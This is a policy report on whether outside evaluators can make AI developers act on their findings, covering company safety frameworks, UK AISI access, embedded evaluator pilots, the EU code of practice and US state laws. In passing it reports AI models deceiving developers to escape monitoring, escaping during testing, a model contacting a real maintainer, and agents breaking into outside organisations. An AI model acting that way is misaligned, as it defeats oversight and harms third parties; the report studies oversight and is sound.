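- **xAI** promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding.
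- **OpenAI** rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026. Gallagher argues that its framework then required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability.
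- **Google** released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 the same month. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said the earlier model's evaluations applied, then added that Google had carried out further ones and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

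xAI's answer is the weakest, since a coding model that deceives its users can do plenty of damage. Google may well have done adequate testing, but outsiders had only its word for it. In all three cases the company interpreted its own rule, and no independent body could settle the disagreement before the release. An evaluator who thinks a finding should trigger a company's safeguards is in the same position.

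### UK AISI's loss of early access

Developers also decide whether an evaluator can test a model at all. On July 8, 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that UK AISI already had pre-release access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek. By the end of September, UK AISI had lost some of that access.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House's request to withhold models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, citing a Politico report that a British official confirmed to Bloomberg. A US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". The US finalised its own voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White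 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. It announced that it was limiting the model to a set of US organisations and working with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would comment on the request. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22.

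The companies would not have broken the Seoul commitments by complying. The commitments give three examples of outside evaluators: independent third parties, a company's home government, and other bodies that government considers appropriate. OpenAI and Anthropic's home government is the US government, so the commitments did not entitle UK AISI to access their models.

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the White House reversed its position after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. Diplomacy therefore restored UK AISI's chance of early access, and UK AISI could lose that chance again the same way.

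### Should Britain require testing by law?

These events strengthened the case for a British testing law. In October Narayan was preparing to say in a speech that the leading AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The legal changes he planned to announce would tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, but they would not require developers to submit models for testing. The business secretary had rejected that idea by December.

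The September request supports both sides. It showed that voluntary access can disappear within weeks for reasons unrelated to safety in Britain. It also showed that a British law might be hard to enforce, because it could require an American company to hand over a model that the US government had asked it to keep in the United States. The company might then not offer the model in Britain at all, as the business secretary feared.

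The law would also have to define what developers must submit. eWeek notes that evaluators could test just the underlying model, or an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. UK AISI's July incident suggests that testing only the model would miss some of the worst behaviour, since Claude Mythos 5 could not have approached a real software maintainer without internet access. A right to test would not oblige the developer to respond to the results, so Parliament would have to add that duty separately.

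### The promises to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during training. Amodei committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its competitors did. On September 12 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators similar access at OpenAI.

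Amodei compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority held by METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges is right about authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But the conclusion that METR cannot be a meaningful check goes too far, since METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's arguments and Anthropic has revised reports in response to its comments.

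More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, among other things.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. If that works, an embedded team could check for itself whether the company had retrained a model or rewritten a filter, which outsiders cannot do.

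OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

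Apollo's terms are the most informative about what happens after an unwelcome finding. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, but this is a much weaker check than requiring OpenAI to say which recommendations it accepts.

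Critics argue that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from, particularly after OpenAI fired a researcher who said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

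OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI presents the pilots as satisfying the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly do, but that they fall short of Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He also credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. Apollo is due to stay for four months, so outsiders probably won't learn until 2027 how often OpenAI asks for redactions or refuses to confirm what its employees said.

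## What does the EU code of practice add?

When xAI, OpenAI and Google explained why their own safety rules did not apply to a new model, nobody outside the companies could overrule them, but a regulator in the European Union now can. The EU AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that offer the most capable models in Europe, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting those duties.

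Neither the Act nor the code lets an outside evaluator block a release. But a developer that signs the code promises to tell the AI Office, in a confidential report, what the evaluator found and how those findings affected its decision to release the model.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose misuse or failure could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that its rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces their statement and the chapter's official text, which is the source of the measure numbers below.

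Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The code adds a requirement to use outside evaluators, but a company may ignore the code and show another way that it obeys the law. Signing is attractive because regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

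OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators. Meta refused to sign. As long as a company stays outside the code, it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough, and it could argue that internal testing satisfies Article 55. (The list of more than 180 signatories in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* belongs to a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.)

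### When a developer must bring in outsiders

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk as part of the full pre-release assessment. Signatories must consider at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

The evaluators should get "adequate" access, including, where appropriate, the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Appendix 3.4 gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. On paper, this is far better than the ordinary user's access most outside evaluators have had. But the developer decides what is adequate and appropriate unless the AI Office objects.

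The developer also chooses the evaluator, though it must explain its choice to the AI Office (Measure 7.4). Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 without UK AISI's involvement would not breach Appendix 3.5 if another qualified evaluator had tested the model.

To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and the developer must not control its conclusions. METR probably qualifies, even though AI companies give it free computing. A small firm that earned most of its income from one developer probably would not. How the definition applies to contracts like OpenAI's with METR, which let OpenAI block publication but not dictate METR's conclusions, is less clear. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on such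 questions.

A developer can do without outside evaluators in two situations, one of which is when it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risks, but it does not have to postpone the launch.

The other is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for the risk in question. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Commission published the code, or one that has since been through the full assessment. Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And the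 two models must have no known differences in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises this exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". That summary is too generous, because the developer makes the comparison itself. The benchmark condition excludes a new model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors, so the exception should rarely apply to a major launch. The condition about known differences is weaker, because a developer's failure to notice a difference is poor evidence that none exists. For example, Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal how misaligned Claude Mythos 5 was.

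The code is also lenient about which models can serve as reference models. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, early enough to qualify by date alone, although Anthropic released it without a re-test by Apollo Research. However, the code excludes a model if there are other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

### One adverse finding, step by step

Suppose an evaluator discovers a month before launch that a new model can help an unskilled attacker break into a hospital's network, and tells the developer. At that point, the code does not require either of them to tell the AI Office.

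The developer must consider the finding when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable (Measure 4.1). It applies its own criteria, but it must have written them into its safety framework as measurable levels of risk for dangers like this one. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework (Measure 1.4). This helps settle disputes like the one METR had with OpenAI over gpt-oss, because a regulator can check a result against thresholds that the evaluator may never see. The developer must also leave a safety margin, partly because testing may not have revealed everything the model can do.

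Measure 8.1 calls for someone within the company to oversee how it manages these risks. A company can meet the measure by assigning oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. The board receives outside assurance only "as appropriate", so the evaluator's objection need not reach it. The European Commission considered this measure unclear enough to publish a legal analysis and a checklist, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

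If the developer agrees that the risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 forbids it to go ahead. The developer must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. The same testing rules apply to the second assessment, including the rule on outside evaluators, but the developer need not repeat parts that are "still appropriate". Together, these provisions give a good basis for arguing that an outside evaluator should re-test the repaired fault. No voluntary commitment by the AI companies goes that far. But the code doesn't require the original evaluator to do the re-test, and a developer could argue that its own tests of a new filter are enough.

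If the developer disagrees with the evaluator, it can release the model anyway, but must justify this in a Model Report to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, the report must contain:

- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
- an account of how the developer decided to proceed, including "whether and how" outside evaluators' input informed the decision

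This is the closest the code comes to a duty to respond. A developer that rejects a warning has to explain to a regulator why the model is still acceptable. But it doesn't have to answer the evaluator, who has no right to read the explanation, or address each of the evaluator's recommendations. The developer could probably describe the evaluator's influence in a sentence or two and spend the rest of the section on its own tests.

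The AI Office does get evidence it can use to challenge such an account. Measure 7.3 requires all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, a description of how the testers got them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave much less detail.

Under Measure 7.4, the developer also gives the AI Office any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The AI Office may therefore not receive the evaluator's own report, but it should still receive the result. It is less certain to receive a finding about an early snapshot, because the developer could say that the finding is no longer relevant to the model it is releasing, as Anthropic might have done with Apollo's warning about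 Claude Opus 4.

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market (Measure 7.7), so the AI Office may first learn of the objection on launch day. The Office can agree to wait another 15 business days for the report if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the developer's justification but need not include the evaluators' reports, so the Office may read the developer's side of a disagreement three weeks before the evaluator's.

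If the developer changes the model later, it must update the report and include a changelog of what it changed in the report and why (Measure 7.6). Public documents rarely include a dated record of changes like this. If a deliberate change to the model is large enough to undermine the original justification, the developer must complete a new assessment before customers get the changed version.

The public may see very little of a developer's Model Report. The developer must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards (Measure 10.2). The summary has to describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but it does not have to mention that an evaluator objected.

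| Stage | Developer's duty | What the AI Office sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator reports the finding | Weigh it against written risk criteria (4.1) | The criteria, but not yet the finding | Perhaps a summary of the criteria |
| Developer repairs the fault before release | Add safeguards and assess again (4.2) | Nothing until the Model Report | Nothing |
| Developer releases the model | Justify the decision (7.2) | Reasons and results, and the evaluator's report if confidentiality allows | A summary, if necessary |
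| Developer changes the model later | Update the report where the change is material (7.6) | The new report and changelog, within five business days of approval | Perhaps an updated summary |
| The model causes a serious incident | Report the incident and the response (9.2, 9.3) | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing that the code requires |

An evaluator who believes that the developer has misled the AI Office can try to contact the office directly. The Commission has opened a confidential Whistleblower Tool for people working with providers of AI models, which seems to include outside testers. Under Measure 8.3, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. This would not obviously protect an employee who spoke only to an evaluator such as METR, which is not a public authority.

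### Testing after release

The code gives evaluators more access once a model is on the market. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its chain of thought where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. "Similarly safe" models are also exempt from this measure.

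The developer may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. It also may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

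The 30-day limit gives a developer much less control over publication than OpenAI's right to approve METR's reports, but it appears in the rules on monitoring after release. Appendix 3.5, which covers evaluators who test a model before launch, requires them to protect commercially confidential information and sets no such deadline. A developer could therefore still insist on broad rights to review what these evaluators publish, including findings that might embarrass it on launch day.

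### What the Commission can force a developer to do

If the AI Office finds a developer's justification unconvincing, it can use powers that took effect on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it can request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective or risk-reducing measures. In serious cases it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

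The Commission can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Withholding information or access to a model can itself lead to a fine.

An evaluator's finding can start this process, but the evaluator has no power to complete it. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It may appoint independent experts to carry out that evaluation, so an organisation like METR could in principle test a model for the regulator instead of for the developer. The experts would still only be advising, but the Commission could act on their advice against the developer's wishes.

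The timing limits what these powers can achieve. A developer can launch a model without the AI Office's approval, and the office may not receive the Model Report until launch day or later. A recall would come too late for open weights that people have already downloaded. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, including Claude Opus 4, also have until August 2027 to comply with the rules.

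The Act also creates a formal channel for warnings from scientists. The Commission's Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the stricter systemic-risk rules. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

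The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but the Act does not oblige it to, so the panel, like an evaluator, can advise but cannot block a release. Unlike an evaluator, the panel reports to a body that can demand documents, test the model and order changes. But it may know much less about the model, because it has to ask the Commission to request information from the developer, while an evaluator under contract can see an unreleased version.

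### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

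Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that, according to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, some of the questions were about how much access developers give external evaluators and how they take outside safety recommendations into account. The second question is close to asking for a developer response. Virkkunen did not name the companies that were asked, and said that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. More than 30 companies got separate questions about copyright that August.

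The Commission's tone hardened after that summer's incidents with AI agents. On September 11 its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). It emerged in October that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about agents that had broken into outside organisations. The office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

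Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, probably because many of its duties concern models a company has placed on the market, and a model under test may not be on the market yet. The code's rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks is broader. It also covers development and the company's own use of a model, which Anthropic left out of its reply to Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4. But a signatory's promise can be enforced only as far as the Act allows, and the code sets no date for a Model Report on a model that is never placed on the market.

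*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. A false answer could expose either company to a fine. The public may never see the replies, because the Act obliges the Commission to protect confidential information.

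The enforcement steps reported by late November were all requests for information. The AI Office had held its formal powers for less than four months, and it has said that it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use those powers if the dialogues fail.

### Objections to the exceptions and the secrecy

In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that took part in the drafting, welcomed the requirement for outside evaluation. It also asked for more detailed guidance on such evaluations before and after release, stronger legal protection for evaluators, and clearer rules on when developers must publish summaries and what the summaries should contain. The last request matters most for outsiders, since a developer can currently decide for itself that publication is unnecessary.

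There are good reasons for both exceptions. If developers had to hire outsiders for every small or cheap model, the few qualified evaluators would have less time for the dangerous ones. Without an exception for failed searches, a shortage of evaluators would stop launches or allow a single evaluator to block a launch by declining the work. But a developer could offer terms that no careful evaluator would accept and then report that it had found nobody. It would have to justify its search to the AI Office (Measure 7.4), which could ask to see the terms.

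Secrecy also has a benefit, because developers would have more reason to leave things out of their Model Reports if they expected the text to become public. The AI Office receives these reports without redactions, except those that national security laws require. But the code lets a developer keep private even the fact that it released a model against an evaluator's advice, and that secrecy is much harder to justify.

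A regulator that reads everything could make up for what the public doesn't see, but only if it can verify what developers tell it. In an open letter, The Future Society and two other advocacy groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, objected that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power, and to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

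The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter gave a similar warning when the Commission published it. They wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They pointed to UK AISI, which had recruited leading specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind despite having no rules to enforce. Without such specialists, the AI Office could order a developer to repair a model but would have to take the developer's word that the repair had worked.

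## What have US law and government testing added?

The United States has no federal law like the EU AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable models, but none lets an evaluator block a release or requires a developer to reply to an evaluator. The federal government tests models under voluntary agreements, but it has other ways to keep a model off the market. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

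### What developers must disclose about outside testing

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) came first and has applied since January 2026. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315, which both take effect on January 1, 2027, although some of the main duties in Illinois start a year later. In all three states, the strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold.

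When such a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report, and a system card can serve as one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The same words appear in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the amendment that rewrote the RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

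A developer could probably satisfy the clause on evaluators by naming METR and giving the number of weeks it spent testing, or by writing that no outsider took part. The requirements could be read more strictly, because the developer must also summarise the results of assessments under its own safety framework. If the framework counts outside tests as assessments, the summary must include their results, but the developer writes both the framework and the summary. A model snapshot that only evaluators see doesn't require a report, because none of the laws treats sharing a model for evaluation as deploying it.

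None of the three laws requires a developer to tell an evaluator which findings it accepts. California and Illinois did create a similar duty toward employees. If a safety employee anonymously reports a serious danger, the developer must give that employee monthly updates on the investigation and the developer's response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the monthly updates as an Illinois improvement on California's law, SB 53, but SB 53 already required them. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. An outside evaluator who reports the same danger has no right to an update in any of the three states.

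| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure about outside evaluators | Extent of their involvement | Extent of their involvement | Extent of their involvement |
| Written answer to their findings | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
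| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### An evaluator's warning as evidence

All three laws forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. An outside warning probably has the most legal force under this ban.

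If an evaluator warns that a model gives novices usable help with a biological weapon, the developer would probably break the law by stating in the system card that outside testing raised no serious concerns, or by falsely claiming to have fixed the problem. The case is less clear if the card names the evaluator but omits the warning, because the state would have to argue that the omission made the card misleading.

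The laws exempt reasonable statements that the developer made in good faith, so a developer with sound reasons for thinking the evaluator is wrong can publish its own view. But a developer with a detailed written warning in its files would struggle to argue that it had never heard of the danger.

A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, so an evaluator can't, even if a developer misrepresents the evaluator's findings.

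A large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces the same penalties, which makes some voluntary promises enforceable. California's attorney general could now ask a court to settle a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. If a developer's framework promised a written reply to every outside evaluator, the state could enforce that promise.

But developers don't have to promise this, and they can rewrite their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Vague promises are also hard to break. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, California might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

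### Findings the state never sees

An attorney general might not know about a warning they could act on. None of the three laws requires anyone to send the state an evaluator's report, and the evaluator has often signed a non-disclosure agreement.

Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, normally every three months. An outside evaluator's advice against internal use might reach officials through these summaries. But Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4 might not have been included, because Apollo did not think the snapshot it tested could cause a catastrophe.

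Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but few evaluation findings would count. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Apollo designed its tests to elicit deception, so the deception it found would not count. The exclusion is reasonable because developers would otherwise have less incentive to test for deception, but it means the state may not learn that a model deceives its developer until it does so outside such a test.

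Real attacks can fall outside the definition too. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover that summer's hack by OpenAI's models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage will usually fall below the law's thresholds.

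The California and Illinois laws forbid developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The laws do not mention reports to outside evaluators, so they, like the EU code's rule against retaliation, might not protect an employee who took the same concern to an evaluator such as METR.

### The Illinois audit

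From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the act's safety and transparency rules. Davis Wright Tremaine considers this the most significant difference among the three laws.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the act, but it may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and the rationale for it, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls.

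Nothing in the act stops or delays a release, or suspends a model, after an adverse audit, and a yearly audit may come months after a launch. The developer doesn't have to accept or answer the auditor's recommendations, but it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If the auditor reports that the developer broke its own framework, the attorney general could use the report as evidence in seeking a penalty.

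The audit could also independently check a repair, because the rules the auditor examines include the ban on false statements. If a system card claims that the developer retrained a model after an evaluator's warning, the auditor would have good reason to ask for the training records, which outsiders almost never see. But the act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the evaluator's test, and an auditor could probably meet the requirements by reviewing documents alone.

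The act entitles state officials to the auditor's report only with the developer's redactions, and the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, normally receives Model Reports in full.

### Stronger bills and California's next steps

California and New York both came close to making some releases illegal. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required safeguards, subject to outside auditing, before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

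In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from deploying models that could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The 2026 amendment removed that ban. Neither version let an evaluator block a release, but under the first, a developer that released a model after an evaluator had called its risks unreasonable would have faced much greater legal risk than it does now.

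MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that New York's legislators also dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits, but let the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting or publication rules. The department could perhaps use this power to make developers publish their answers to evaluators without another law.

California is still deciding how to apply SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies, which have most of the relevant expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. It calls the law a critical first step. Its recommendations for California include strengthening the "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensuring that the government receives enough information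 about serious incidents.

So far SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but the act does not give it the power to test a model, inspect a company or demand an evaluator's findings. The level of detail in safety frameworks, which the Carnegie report discusses, could make a difference here. If a framework specifies what the company will do after an adverse outside finding, the attorney general can enforce that commitment.

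California has started to build a supply of AI auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two recent laws. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors that companies may choose to use, and a court may consider such an audit if someone later sues over harm from AI. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

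In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations by November 16 on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Any new requirement would probably face a federal challenge, because a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

### What CAISI can do with a finding

CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers let it evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. The government has since renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan.

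CAISI oversees a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which evaluates models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the government announced this work in May 2026 without disclosing the details of its agreements or any controls it expected to impose after a bad result. Developers have acted on CAISI's reports, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, but the public can't tell whether the agreements require them to respond.

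The public may also have less access to CAISI's findings. On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* adds that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and that the pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order. Later that month, US Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

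Budd's examples of useful CAISI publications were all about models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A halt would therefore leave the public with less information about foreign models, but it would matter more for American ones, because CAISI tests those before release, when few others can.

### The June 2026 executive order

In early May the White House was considering an order to require government approval before AI models could be released. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, Trump was due to sign a draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. On June 2 Trump signed a scaled-back version, which sets up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release and imposes no new mandatory rules.

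The order created a second testing system alongside CAISI's. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Budd points out in a letter that the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. A developer could therefore be unaware of an adverse finding about its model, and so be unable to respond to it or fix the fault.

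The agencies may also lack the staff for this work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the Trump administration has cut CISA's workforce by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

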